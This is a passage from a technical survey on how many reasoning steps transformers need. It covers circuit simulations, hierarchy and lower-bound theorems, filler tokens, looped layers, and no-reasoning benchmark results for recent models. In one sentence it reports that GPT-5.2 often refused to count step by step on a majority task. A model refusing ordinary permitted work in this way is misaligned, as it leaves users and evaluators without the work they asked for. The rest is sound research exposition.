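Li and colleagues reach a similar result by simulating circuits, with one token for each gate. The vector for each position stores the type of the next gate and the addresses of its two inputs. Attention fetches the values of those inputs, the feed-forward network computes the gate, and the model writes the result. For the circuit "*x*₂ and not *x*₁" with the inputs *x*₁ = 0 and *x*₂ = 1, it writes 1 for the NOT gate and then 1 for the AND gate. So a transformer with *T* steps can evaluate any circuit with about *T* gates, however deep.

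This construction uses a constant number of bits per value and vectors whose length grows with log *n*. With constant precision, the gain over a single pass doesn't depend on any conjecture, because a single pass can't solve parity. About *n* steps are enough, since a circuit with about *n* gates can solve it. If vector length may grow polynomially and precision logarithmically, each step can compute a whole TC0 circuit instead of one gate.

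With polynomially many steps, Li and colleagues obtain P/poly, the class of problems that polynomial-size circuits can solve without the uniformity condition. P/poly is larger than P, and the extra power comes from allowing a different transformer for each input length, with a different circuit stored in its position vectors, not from writing tokens. P is the better comparison for a single program that handles all lengths.

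These simulations produce chains of machine states and gate values that look nothing like a person's working. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, show that ordinary written mathematics can do the job too. One of their tasks is to evaluate expressions such as

$$(7+5)\div(6+4\times3-2\times7).$$

The model rewrites the expression, carrying out one operation each time, until only the answer, 3, is left. To keep the set of number tokens finite, the theorems use arithmetic modulo a prime, where numbers wrap around like hours on a clock.

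If TC0 and NC1 differ, no log-precision transformer with a fixed number of layers can evaluate all such expressions in a single pass, even if its width grows polynomially. With written steps, five layers with five heads each are enough, and the width can stay constant. Feng and colleagues prove the same contrast for systems of linear equations, which a four-layer transformer can solve by writing out the elimination of one variable at a time. These models have a constant size, but their weight values may grow with the maximum input length. The proofs therefore give a transformer for each maximum length, and do not show that one set of weights works for all of them.

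Feng and colleagues then consider dynamic programming, a general method that splits a problem into overlapping subproblems and solves them in an order that makes earlier answers available to later ones. One example is edit distance, the lowest cost of turning one string into another by inserting, deleting and replacing letters. The subproblem (*j*, *k*) is to turn the first *j* letters of one string into the first *k* letters of the other. Its answer depends on three smaller subproblems:

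$$(j-1,k),\quad (j,k-1)\quad\text{and}\quad (j-1,k-1).$$

Two strings of 20 letters give 21 × 21 = 441 subproblems, and the model writes down their answers in turn.

The theorem covers any dynamic program with polynomially many subproblems, as long as each subproblem depends on a fixed number of input symbols and earlier answers, and a small network can approximate the rules that connect the subproblems. It assumes a simplified model that feeds its numerical outputs back in as vectors, without converting them to tokens.

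In experiments on arithmetic, equations, edit distance and one other dynamic programming task, three-layer transformers trained on worked solutions scored almost perfectly. Models with up to five layers that were trained to answer directly mostly scored below 60%.

### Unlimited steps

If a model can write any number of tokens and its own output determines when it stops, it can be Turing-complete, meaning that for every problem a computer program can solve, there is a setting of the weights that solves it. Jorge Pérez and colleagues proved this in 2021 for a transformer with hard attention and unlimited precision. Merrill and Sabharwal note that this model also had no layer normalisation, and that its vector for position *i* contained *i*, 1/*i* and 1/*i*², the first of which grows without limit.

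Proofs for softmax attention took longer. In *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete*, Jiang, Hahn and colleagues (2025) write that all previous proofs had used hard attention, because it was unclear how softmax could locate the head on a tape. They avoid the tape by simulating a counter machine, a computer whose memory consists of a few whole numbers that it can increase, decrease and compare with zero. Counter machines are also Turing-complete, and softmax attention suits them because a count is easy to extract from an average. If the tokens record every change to a counter, the model finds the counter's value by comparing the number of increases with the number of decreases.

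Counting loses the order of the input, so without position information these programs can't recognise palindromes, even with unlimited steps. Jiang and colleagues add an attention term that depends on the relative positions of two tokens, which is enough for full Turing completeness. They also multiply attention scores by log *n* so that attention stays focused as the input gets longer.

A proof of this kind does not show that the simulation is efficient. The value of a counter made from tokens is at most a constant multiple of the number of tokens, and there are $2^n$ different strings of *n* bits. Storing such a string in a fixed number of counters therefore takes exponentially many tokens in the worst case. The result by Jiang and colleagues does not replace the simulation by Merrill and Sabharwal, which needs only one token for each step of the machine.

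*The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) includes an efficient simulation of a machine by a hard-attention transformer whose weights take only three values. The number of tokens is proportional to the machine's running time plus the input length. But the transformer's depth and width grow with the logarithm of the time limit, so a longer computation needs a larger model.

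### Do more steps always help?

The equivalence with P treats all polynomial budgets alike. It leaves open whether *n*² steps can solve anything that *n* steps can't. For Turing machines, Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns settled the corresponding question in 1965 with the time hierarchy theorem, which says that slightly more time always makes more problems solvable. Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, prove a similar theorem for intermediate steps:

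$$\mathrm{CoT}(r(n)) \subsetneq \mathrm{CoT}(r(n)^{1+\varepsilon})$$

for every ε above zero and every budget *r*(*n*) of at least *n* that a machine can compute efficiently and that grows without sudden jumps. No complexity conjecture is necessary. So $n^{1.01}$ steps can solve problems that *n* steps cannot.

The usual proof for Turing machines relies on a universal machine, which can run any other machine from its description. Le and colleagues see no clean way to define a transformer that runs other transformers like this, so they start from the simulations by Merrill and Sabharwal. Rounding the quadratic cost up to a cube for simplicity, they get

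$$\mathrm{CoT}(t) \subseteq \mathrm{TIME}(t^3) \subsetneq \mathrm{TIME}(t^9) \subseteq \mathrm{CoT}(t^9).$$

This shows that *t*⁹ steps can solve more problems than *t* steps, which is a very coarse result. With the quadratic bound and two time classes that are closer together, the exponent 9 could be lowered to any number above 2. But this method can't separate *n* steps from *n*², because each new token attends to all earlier ones, which makes the Turing machine's simulation quadratically slower.

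Le and colleagues close the gap with padding, a standard technique that makes inputs artificially longer. Suppose, for contradiction, that transformers could solve no more problems in *n*² steps than in *n* steps. Take any problem that a transformer *T* solves in *n*³ steps, and add $n^{1.5}$ stars to the end of each input. The padded input has length *N*, roughly $n^{1.5}$. Since *n*³ is then about *N*², a version of *T* that ignores the stars solves the padded problem in about *N*² steps.

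By assumption, some transformer *S* also solves the padded problem in about *N* steps. A transformer *R* can then solve the original problem by writing the stars itself and continuing as *S* would. This takes about $2n^{1.5}$ steps, which is less than *n*² for long inputs. So any problem that can be solved in *n*³ steps can be solved in *n*², and therefore in *n*. Repeating the argument raises the exponent from 3 to 5 and then to 9, which contradicts the coarse result.

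Padding is harder in a transformer than in a Turing machine because the stars would distort every average that *T* computes. Le and colleagues prevent the written tokens from attending to the stars. They also copy the vector at the last real input token to the end of the padding, so that *T* begins writing exactly as it would without the stars. Their position vectors contain numbers that depend on the length of the padded input.

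The proof shows that harder problems exist at every level but doesn't identify a natural example. It also doesn't work for budgets below *n*, because the model has to write the padding itself. Le and colleagues leave open that case and whether increasing the number of steps by only a logarithmic factor would help.

No fixed power of *n* is therefore a large enough budget for all of P. If the budget can be any polynomial, however, a model can solve the same problems as an ordinary computer that runs in polynomial time. These include parity, the permutation problem, reachability and the chain of lookups. They certainly don't include some others, such as perfect play in chess generalised to an *n* × *n* board, but ordinary computers can't solve those efficiently either.

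## How many intermediate steps does a problem need?

Companies that run language models often limit how many tokens a model may write before it answers, because every token takes computing time. Users of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, can set its thinking budget to between 128 and 32,768 tokens. A step lower bound is a proof that a problem needs at least a certain number of intermediate steps. If a problem needed at least *n* steps on inputs of length *n*, a model limited to 1,000 tokens could not solve it when *n* exceeds 1,000, whatever its weights. A developer could then cite the token limit as evidence that the model lacks an ability, and outsiders can check that limit more easily than they can check weights.

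The results in the previous section don't give useful bounds for particular problems. Problems outside TC0 need more than logarithmically many steps, but the base-2 logarithm of a million is only about 20, and the hierarchy theorem gives no natural problem as an example.

Proving that a problem needs far more than *n* tokens may be out of reach for now. A transformer can simulate a Turing machine with about one token per step, so a proof that some problem needs *n*² tokens would also prove that Turing machines need about *n*² steps. Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* that such proofs have been extremely hard to find. This is true even for NP-complete problems, which most theorists believe have no polynomial-time method. The known bounds for specific problems are therefore roughly linear.

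### Bounds for hard attention

The theorems by Amiri and colleagues apply to transformers with hard attention and do not depend on any conjecture from complexity theory. They hold even if each input length has its own transformer, with vectors of any width, as long as the number of layers and heads stays fixed.

| Problem | Steps needed, at least in proportion to | Length of the best chain they construct |
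|---|---|---|
| Parity of *N* bits | *N* | *N* |
| Middle digit of the product of two *N*-digit binary numbers | *N* | *N* log *N*, for the whole product |
| Median of *N* numbers | *N* | *N* |
| Reachability with *E* one-way links and *V* nodes, without loops | *E* log *V* | *E* log *V* |

The chain for parity gives the running parity after each bit, and the one for the median lists the smaller half of the numbers in order. The chain for multiplication uses a fast Fourier transform, and the one for reachability uses breadth-first search, which explores the graph outwards from the starting node.

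The reachability bound comes from parity. For each position in a bit string, the graph has an "even" node and an "odd" node. A 0 links each node to the next node of the same kind, and a 1 links it to the next node of the other kind. A route leads from the first even node to the last even node exactly when the string has an even number of ones.

An attention head copies from only one position, but the whole input can affect which position that is. For example, a single head can check whether a string contains any 0 by attending to a 0 if there is one. So the parity bound doesn't follow just from the fact that every bit matters and a head copies from one position.

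The actual proof extends Hahn's argument for a single pass. It fixes more and more input bits until the model's answer can no longer change:

1. Fix some of the bits so that each vector the model computes from the input depends on at most *c* of the bits that are still free. The number *c* depends on the number of layers and heads but not on *N*, and a large share of the bits, say 90%, can stay free.
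2. Consider the pass that produces the first written token. For each head, find the position that could reach the highest score under any setting of the free bits. Fix the bits that this position's vector depends on, at most *c* of them, so that it does reach that score. The head now always copies the same vector.
3. Repeat this for every layer and every later token.

With *H* heads in each of *L* layers, each written token uses up at most *cHL* free bits. If *t* tokens use up fewer than 0.9*N* bits, at least one bit is still free, although everything the model writes is now constant. Flipping that bit changes the parity but not the answer. A correct model therefore needs

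$$t \ge \frac{0.9N}{cHL}.$$

The constant *c* becomes enormous after only a few layers. It starts at 1, and each layer multiplies it by at least $2^cH+1$. With one head per layer, it is at least 3 after one layer, 27 after two, and about 3.6 billion after three. For a three-layer model, the formula doesn't guarantee even one step until the input has about 12 billion bits.

The same method proves that every regular language either lies in AC0 and needs no steps, or needs a number of steps proportional to *N*. The content of the tokens also matters. A model that can write only filler tokens, such as dots, cannot compute parity with any polynomial number of them.

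Amiri and colleagues then trained small softmax transformers to see how short the chains could be. For parity on strings of up to 500 bits, they kept only every *k*th running parity, and two-layer models succeeded for *k* up to about 3. For the median, leaving out every second number caused occasional failures. On graphs of 5 to 35 nodes, models that wrote out the search were almost always right, while models without a chain did no better than chance on all but the smallest graphs. Multiplication with the Fourier chain was more than 99.8% accurate for 8- to 16-bit numbers. These results show that models can learn the long chains. The failures with shorter chains may come from training, since nobody has proved that softmax models need the longer ones.

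### Softmax attention can need fewer steps

These bounds don't carry over to the softmax attention that real models use. Chiang and Cholak's transformers solve parity with no intermediate steps. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) cites a newer construction by Kozachinskiy and colleagues that does so without layer normalisation. If vectors may get longer with the input, as Amiri and colleagues allow, log-precision softmax transformers can also multiply numbers and find the median in a single pass, since both problems are in TC0.

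Amiri and colleagues defend their choice on practical grounds. Softmax transformers struggle to learn problems in which changing almost any part of the input can change the answer, so in practice they need intermediate steps anyway. Whether they could learn a chain much shorter than *N* is an open problem.

A softmax model that writes intermediate steps can also do several operations in one pass. *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (2026) proves that one softmax layer with *k* heads can compute the parity of *k* bits but not of *k* + 1. If a model with 64 heads could apply such a layer to successive blocks of the input, each written token could combine the running parity with 63 new bits, and a string of 100,000 bits would take about 1,600 tokens. The number of steps would still be proportional to the input length, but the model could now solve the problem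 within a cap of 2,000 tokens.

### Limiting the flow of information

Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning about Reasoning*, limit how much information can reach the end of the input, whatever kind of attention carries it. They use an abstract model called the bounded attention prefix oracle, or BAPO, which Schnabel and colleagues introduced in 2025. It cuts the input at some point into a prefix and a suffix, and has three parts:

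- A function *f* reads the prefix and produces a summary of *a* bits, without seeing the suffix.
- A function *g* uses the suffix to give each prefix token a score, and retrieves up to *b* tokens with the highest scores.
- A function *h* produces the answer from the summary, the retrieved tokens and the whole suffix.

These can be any functions, including ones that no computer could calculate. A BAPO solves a problem only if *h* gives the right answer for every input, every place to cut it and every way of breaking ties between scores. A problem is BAPO-easy if some fixed *a* and *b* are enough for inputs of every length, and BAPO-hard otherwise.

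Parity is BAPO-easy, because the summary only has to record whether the prefix has an even or odd number of ones. Majority is BAPO-hard, because a fixed number of bits can't record the difference between the number of ones and zeros in a prefix of any length. Parity therefore needs no intermediate steps in the BAPO model, but about *N* in the hard-attention model.

To model a chain of thought, Tomlinson and colleagues apply the same BAPO again for each new token, with the input and all earlier tokens as its input. The vocabulary may grow only in proportion to the set of symbols used in the input. Otherwise a single token could store a count of any size. With *a* and *b* fixed, they prove these bounds:

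| Problem | Tokens needed, at least in proportion to | Length of the best chain they construct |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of *n* bits | *n* | *n* log *n* |
| Whether two numbers in a list of *n* add up with the last one to a multiple of a given number | *n* | *n* |
| Reachability with *n* nodes and *m* one-way links | *m* | *n*² |

Some BAPO-hard problems need fewer tokens. For example, following a chain of pointers through a list takes only one token per pointer, however long the list is.

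The constructions use a stricter version of the model, in which *f* must work within the same limits as the rest of the model. Without this rule, a BAPO could solve any yes-or-no problem with *n* + 1 tokens by writing out a second copy of the input. Either the prefix or the suffix would then contain a complete copy wherever the cut falls, so *f* or *h* could give the answer directly. The original model therefore can't be used to prove that a yes-or-no problem needs more than *n* + 1 tokens.

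The bound for majority depends on *a* staying fixed as inputs grow. Merrill and colleagues showed that a single averaging head can solve majority in one pass if the number of bits per value grows logarithmically with input length. BAPO assumes that real models cannot reliably pass on that much information. This is a claim about trained models, so it needs experimental evidence.

### A cap of 1,000 tokens

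Suppose a model has to solve the majority problem for a string of 100,000 bits and may write at most 1,000 tokens. The proof by Tomlinson and colleagues gives an explicit bound for this case. It puts decoy bits in the prefix so that *g* retrieves only decoys, and each token the model writes may require more of them. If the string has room for enough decoys, two prefixes are left that look the same to *h* but require different answers. Ignoring a small correction, the number of tokens must be at least

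$$t \ge \frac{n}{2^{2a+2}\,b}.$$

| Summary bits *a* and retrieved tokens *b* | Minimum tokens for 100,000 bits | Does the bound rule out a cap of 1,000? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 each | About 6,250 | Yes |
| 2 each | About 780 | No |
| 4 each | About 24 | No |
| 10 each | Less than 1 | No |

If *a* and *b* are both 1, the model gets at least one string of 100,000 bits wrong, but it may still be right about most strings people give it. The difficult strings in the proof have almost equal numbers of ones and zeros. If 60% of the bits are ones, in random order, counting the first 500 bits almost always gives the right answer.

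If *a* and *b* are both 2, the bound no longer conflicts with the cap. This doesn't prove that 1,000 tokens are enough, because a lower bound can't show that a model can solve the problem.

Tomlinson and colleagues don't estimate *a* and *b* for any real model. The vectors in a large model have room for thousands of bits, though the model may reliably use far fewer. A developer would have to prove that *a* and *b* are small for its own system to turn this bound into a limit on ability. The theorem does establish that if *a* and *b* are fixed, no fixed cap is enough for inputs of every length.

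### How much frontier models write

Tomlinson and colleagues tested two models from 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on the three problems in their table. The size parameter *n* ranged from 5 to 101, with 500 questions for each size. With reasoning off, GPT-5.2's accuracy quickly fell to chance as *n* grew. With reasoning on, its accuracy was almost perfect at every effort setting, and the number of reasoning tokens grew roughly in proportion to *n*. On two BAPO-easy problems, finding the largest number in a list and checking whether two strings are equal, its token use levelled off instead.

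Gemini used far more tokens, about 8,000 to 9,000 at *n* = 101 on both the majority and number-matching problems. Its accuracy on majority still fell to about 75% for the longer strings.

To test smaller budgets, Tomlinson and colleagues turned off GPT-5.2's internal reasoning and told it to solve each problem in exactly 50, 100 or 200 words. On number matching and reachability, GPT-5.2 regained only part of its lost accuracy with 50 or 100 words, but with 200 words it was almost perfect at *n* = 101. The majority test was less informative because GPT-5.2 often refused to count step by step or immediately gave a wrong total.

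These results are consistent with the linear bounds, but they don't establish the minimum number of tokens. A model may fail with 100 words because it hasn't found a compact method, even if one exists. Models that choose the length themselves may also use more tokens than necessary. Amiri and colleagues found that the length of correct reasoning by DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1-mini grew at least linearly with input size on parity, multiplication and the median. But DeepSeek-R1 multiplied by the school method, which takes about *N*² steps, although a chain of *N* log *N* steps exists.

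*When Reasoning Meets Its Laws* (2025) proposes that reasoning length should grow in proportion to the smallest number of elementary steps needed to solve a question. That number is generally infeasible to compute, so evaluators can't rely on it to decide how much reasoning to allow for a task.

A smaller budget sometimes improves results. In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026), researchers cut off open models' reasoning at a token limit on theory-of-mind tasks, which test understanding of what other people believe. On one benchmark, a suitable limit consistently gave better results than letting the models stop on their own. The best limit ranged from 1,000 to 2,000 tokens, depending on the model and the benchmark.

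More tokens don't guarantee success either. On the puzzles in *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), Kimi K2 consistently generated the most tokens but did no better than GPT-5, and the hardest puzzles remained largely unsolved even with large token budgets.

### Steps outside the cap

A limit on how many tokens a model can hold at once doesn't necessarily limit the total number of steps. In summarised chain of thought, a model replaces its earlier reasoning with a summary and continues from there. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* shows that such models can simulate a Turing machine, and that their size needs to grow only with the logarithm of the machine's memory, not of its running time.

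If the model can run code, it can write a short program that counts the ones. As long as the program can read the input directly, it can be the same length for a hundred bits as for a million. Tomlinson and colleagues say that their theoretical model leaves out tool use, among other things.

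## What do the bounds say about a real model of fixed size?

The TC0 bound concerns inputs that grow without limit, while a real model can only read what fits in its context window. If TC0 and NC1 differ, every transformer with a fixed number of layers gets some sequence of permutations wrong in a single pass. But the theorem doesn't give the length of that sequence, which might be 50 permutations or too many to fit in any context window.

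### Ten rounds for 1,024 permutations

Merging neighbouring instructions in pairs solves a cup problem with 1,024 instructions in ten rounds. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B has 80 layers, so each round could use up to eight of them. The TC0 bound therefore doesn't rule out the model solving the problem at this length.

Width can replace some of the depth. Merging four instructions at a time takes five rounds instead of ten, but the lookup table for a single merge grows from 14,400 entries to about 207 million.

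Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, call a solution a shortcut if its depth grows more slowly than the input. They prove that every finite automaton has a shortcut whose depth is proportional to log *n*. Many automata need even less. For a robot that moves left and right along a row of squares and stops at the walls, two layers can find the final square, however long the row and the list of moves. (The feed-forward networks do get wider as the list grows.)

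More generally, constant depth is enough for any automaton that can be built from memory cells and counters that wrap around. The five-cup automaton can't be built this way, and Liu and colleagues show that it has a constant-depth shortcut only if TC0 equals NC1.

Their logarithmic construction needs different weights for each input length. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) gives one that uses the same weights for every length and repeats a block of layers more times for longer inputs. The hard part is keeping track of the merging. If the results of the first round are at every second position, those of the next round at every fourth, and so on, the model has to compute whether the result at each position is still needed. This requires division, which the paper shows seven layers can do.

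For example, this is how position 11 finds its remainder when divided by 4. Each position that is a multiple of 4 stores its own quotient, so position 8 stores 2. Position 11 attends to position 8, the nearest multiple of 4 at or before it, and copies the 2. It then counts the positions up to itself that have the quotient 2, leaving out the first. These are positions 9, 10 and 11, so the remainder is 3.

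The full construction repeats a block of eight layers ⌈log₂ *n*⌉ times and adds nine more, which makes 89 layers for 1,024 instructions. If the layers may all have different weights, as in an ordinary transformer, the number falls to

$$4\lceil \log_2 n\rceil + 5,$$

or 45 layers. For reachability, a similar construction needs $2\lceil \log_2 n\rceil + 18$ layers for a graph with *n* nodes. These formulas also give the largest input that each construction can handle with a given number of layers.

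| Layers | Instructions in the cup problem | Nodes in the reachability problem |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 16 | 8 |
| 32 | 64 | 128 |
| 48 | 1,024 | 32,768 |
| 80 | 262,144 | About 2.1 billion |

If each instruction is one token, 80 layers are enough for any cup problem that fits in a context window of 256,000 tokens. A fixed transformer may still have to fail at some length, but that length can be longer than the window.

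For reachability, the context window is a tighter limit than the depth. The construction finds all pairs of nodes connected by a route of at most one link, then at most two, four, eight and so on, by trying every possible midpoint. It uses one token for each pair of nodes and one filler token for each combination of start, midpoint and end. A graph with 63 nodes therefore takes about 254,000 tokens, although 30 layers would be enough.

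Both constructions assume averaging attention and a special form of normalisation. The assumption about attention matters less when inputs have a maximum length, because softmax attention can then imitate averaging attention by scaling up the attention scores.

### How depth grew in trained models

Merrill and Sabharwal also trained transformers with 6 to 24 layers on a version of the cup problem that uses only the 60 even permutations, meaning those that an even number of swaps can produce. This version is just as hard in theory. Each model had to give the combined permutation at every position, and the researchers recorded the furthest position at which it was still at least 95% accurate. Taking the best training run for each depth, they found that the number of layers *d* needed for length *n* was roughly

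$$d = 4.8\log_2 n - 15.8.$$

By this formula, 24 layers can handle about 310 permutations, far more than the 16 in the table. The construction proves that a certain depth is enough, not that a model needs that much. The experiment also used a looser standard, since a model could be wrong 5% of the time. For 1,024 permutations, the formula gives about 32 layers, but this extrapolates beyond the depths of the models trained in the experiment.

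Making the models wider helped much less. Doubling the width of a six-layer model let it handle only about seven more permutations. If that trend continued, a six-layer model would need vectors with about $2^{148}$ coordinates to handle 1,024 permutations. The theory predicts this kind of contrast, because depth only has to grow with log *n*, whereas no polynomial width is enough at fixed depth if TC0 and NC1 differ.

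### Repeated layers and filler tokens

A looped transformer runs a block of layers several times before it produces a token, which adds depth without adding weights. Filler tokens instead add positions, which the layers process in parallel. In *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) determine exactly what each can contribute.

With polynomially many filler tokens and a fixed number of layers, these transformers solve exactly the problems in TC0. The proof describes each problem by a logical formula about positions in the input. Suppose the problem is to decide whether a string of 100 symbols has a *b* somewhere before an *a*. The formula has two variables, *i* and *j*, so the model uses 100² = 10,000 filler tokens, one for each pair of positions.

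1. The filler token for the pair (*i*, *j*) looks up the symbols at those two positions.
2. Its feed-forward network checks whether *i* comes before *j*, with a *b* at *i* and an *a* at *j*.
3. An attention head averages the results over all pairs. The answer is "yes" if the average is above zero.

To test whether most pairs meet the condition, the model can compare the average with one half instead. Formulas that can include this test describe all of TC0. Evaluating a formula with *k* variables takes $n^k$ filler tokens.

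Without filler tokens, an attention head can compare only about *n*² pairs of positions. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (Svete, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the reason earlier work mostly found upper bounds on transformers rather than exact matches with circuit classes.

Filler tokens carry no results back to the first layer, so they make the computation wider but not deeper. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (London and Kanade, 2025) proves that they let models with constant precision solve more problems, if each input length may have its own weights. Without filler tokens, such a model can be simulated by circuits of one fixed polynomial size, and some problems in AC0 need larger circuits. With enough filler tokens, the model can solve those problems too. For logarithmic precision, nobody has proved that filler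 tokens add anything, because the known lower bounds for TC0 circuits are too weak.

Adding loops gives a series of larger classes. AC*ᵈ* and TC*ᵈ* are defined like AC0 and TC0, except that the circuit's depth may grow with $(\log n)^d$. The table gives the classes for transformers with polynomially many filler tokens.

| Times the model repeats its layers | Constant precision | Logarithmic precision |
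|---|---|---|
| A fixed number | AC0 | TC0 |
| Proportional to log *n* | AC1 | TC1 |
| Proportional to $(\log n)^d$ | AC*ᵈ* | TC*ᵈ* |

Svete and colleagues show that these results hold for both averaging and softmax attention and for different widths, as long as each position has enough bits to store its position number. The classes therefore depend much less on technical choices than the classes for transformers without filler tokens do.

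A model that repeats a block of layers log *n* times can solve reachability even with one-way links, but one that writes log *n* steps without repeating the block stays within TC0. Each repetition passes the whole vector at every position back to the bottom of the block, while a written step passes back a single token.

But loops are more limited than written steps. Even if the number of repetitions can grow as any fixed power of log *n*, the model can solve only problems in NC, the class that parallel computers can solve very quickly. Most theorists believe that NC is smaller than P. If so, Horn-clause satisfiability and the other P-complete problems have no shortcut like the one for the cups, though a model with polynomially many written steps can solve them.

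### Filler tokens in practice

*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) reports that in early tests, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better on common question-answering and mathematics benchmarks with filler tokens than when they answered directly. It cautions that this may not hold for larger models, since the failure could come from scale rather than a limit in principle.

London and Kanade trained small two-layer models on parity and found that filler tokens helped only when the training data also gave, for each filler token, the answer to an intermediate question, such as whether the string had at least 40 ones. Models trained this way did better than models without filler tokens, whose accuracy fell to chance by a string length of 100 bits. No model trained only on the final answer did better than chance at any length.

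Some recent large models benefit without such training. Redwood Research's *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens* reports that counting up from 1 before the answer raised the accuracy of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on fairly easy competition mathematics from 45% to 51%. The model had to answer immediately, without reasoning in words.

One possible explanation is that the longer prompt merely signalled that a correct answer was important. Removing the sentence that explained the filler tokens made little difference (accuracy was still 50.4%), but this doesn't rule out every effect of wording.

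More direct evidence comes from two open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. *Reading Between the Dots* took the keys and values that a model had stored at the filler positions for one question and put them into its run on another. This swapped the answers. The filler positions must therefore have held information that the model used, even though the tokens had no content.

### GPT-6 Astra without written steps

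In September 2026, researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 37 benchmarks without letting it reason in words. They set its reasoning effort to low and told it to answer from recall. OpenAI's interface reports how many hidden reasoning tokens a model has used, and it reported zero for all of the roughly 71,000 samples from the filler-token tests. This check depends on OpenAI's count being accurate.

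| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Chained lookups | 63% | 100% |
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| Hash functions, which scramble an input into a code | 4% | 20% |
| KenKen, a number puzzle with arithmetic clues | 3% | 15% |

Astra made no mistakes on chains of up to ten lookups. It answered almost twice as many competition problems as GPT-5.5 but still failed most of the number puzzles.

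Filler tokens improved its mathematics further. Ten added about 2 percentage points, 100 added 9.5 and 500 added about 12. Going from 500 to 1,000 brought no gain. On hash functions, 500 filler tokens added only about 4 points.

Subramani, in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, ran a less systematic test with 24 questions, many of them newly written, so Astra was unlikely to have seen the answers in training. He collected 540 samples from each of two models, again with zero reported reasoning tokens. He adds that Astra sometimes got the hardest questions wrong, which is further evidence that it wasn't doing long hidden reasoning.

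Every question in one group ends by asking the model to find the inventor a city's airport is named after, count the letters in the inventor's surname, and name the chemical element whose atomic number equals that count. The questions differ in how they identify the city.

| How the question identifies the city | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| By name, as Belgrade | 30% | 100% |
| As the capital furthest downstream on the Danube | 0% | 70% |
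| The same, but with the Danube as the longest river through Ulm | 4% | 62% |
| The same, but with Ulm as Albert Einstein's birthplace | 0% | 20% |

Subramani estimates Astra's limit at roughly four or five steps when some of the facts are fairly rare, compared with two or three for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's limit is well below the ten steps of the lookup benchmark, so the number of steps alone is a poor guide to how difficult a question is for the model.

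### An uncertain time horizon

Evaluators often sum up such results as a time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that a model succeeds at half the time. The researchers who ran the 37 benchmarks estimate that Astra's time horizon without written steps is between 8 minutes and 1 hour, and probably 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate for GPT-5.5 was 3 minutes.

The upper end of Astra's range depends on made-up data. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the benchmarks, and there were too few long tasks to find where it starts to fail. The researchers therefore added ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, and assumed Astra would score zero on all of them. This lowered the central estimate for short-answer tasks from 2.5 hours to about 19 minutes.

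One critic objected that Astra might well succeed on about half of real tasks that take people two to four hours. In his view, it has no well-defined time horizon because its success doesn't fall smoothly with task length. He would say only that the horizon is probably above 8 minutes. The researchers acknowledge that the added zeros are a serious limitation. If they had used three imaginary benchmarks starting at four hours, instead of ten starting at two, their range would have run from 10 minutes to about 5 hours.

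Astra's estimated horizon also varied by benchmark. It was about 24 minutes for competition mathematics but only about 15 seconds for KenKen. Subramani thinks the questions Astra failed would take people who know the relevant facts less than two minutes to answer.

The human times can be uncertain too. Redwood Research's *Measuring no-CoT math time horizon* gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 3.5 minutes, but the human times it uses are Opus 4.5's own estimates. Even accurate times wouldn't measure depth, because a long calculation may consist of many parts that a transformer can do in parallel, and a short puzzle may require many steps in sequence.

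### What Astra's results say about the theorems

Astra's perfect score on ten lookups is consistent with all the theorems. Chen and colleagues showed by construction that eleven layers are enough for ten lookups, even in a small causal transformer.

The problem becomes harder if the number of lookups can grow with the input. It is then complete for L, so no fixed number of layers is enough for every input length unless TC0 equals L. Even so, a model that can look up all the entries in parallel could handle a chain of 1,000 lookups in about ten rounds, because each round doubles the number of lookups covered.

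Failures are equally hard to interpret. GPT-5.5 got 37% of the chained lookups wrong, but this doesn't establish a limit on what a transformer can do in a single pass. The theorems allow an ordinary transformer to solve these problems, and Astra later solved them all. Whether Astra is itself an ordinary transformer is uncertain, since what is known about its design is largely what Raschka, in *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers*, calls rumours. Astra's low scores on Sudoku and KenKen don't confirm an impossibility result either, because puzzles of a fixed size have only finitely many inputs and the TC0 bound therefore doesn't apply to them.

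The measurements can refute claims about models of a particular size, such as the claim that no current model can follow ten lookups without writing anything down. To test whether depth limits a model as the theory predicts, researchers have to vary the number of layers and the length of the problem, as Merrill and Sabharwal did with their small models. One set of scores from a finished model can't separate the effect of depth from that of better training.

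## Can training find the solutions that the theorems allow?

A possibility result proves that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. Learnability is the question of whether training will find them with a realistic amount of data.

Parity is in TC0, and Chiang and Cholak built transformers that solve it in a single pass. But Amiri and colleagues note that practical transformers consistently have trouble learning it on long inputs.

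Training is meant to reduce the loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's answers are on the training data. Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly makes the small change to the weights that lowers the loss fastest. It can easily miss a solution if the loss is low only very close to it and nearly constant farther away. Chiang and Cholak's parity solution seems to be of this kind, because a small change to one of its numbers greatly increased the loss.

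### Why parity solutions are fragile

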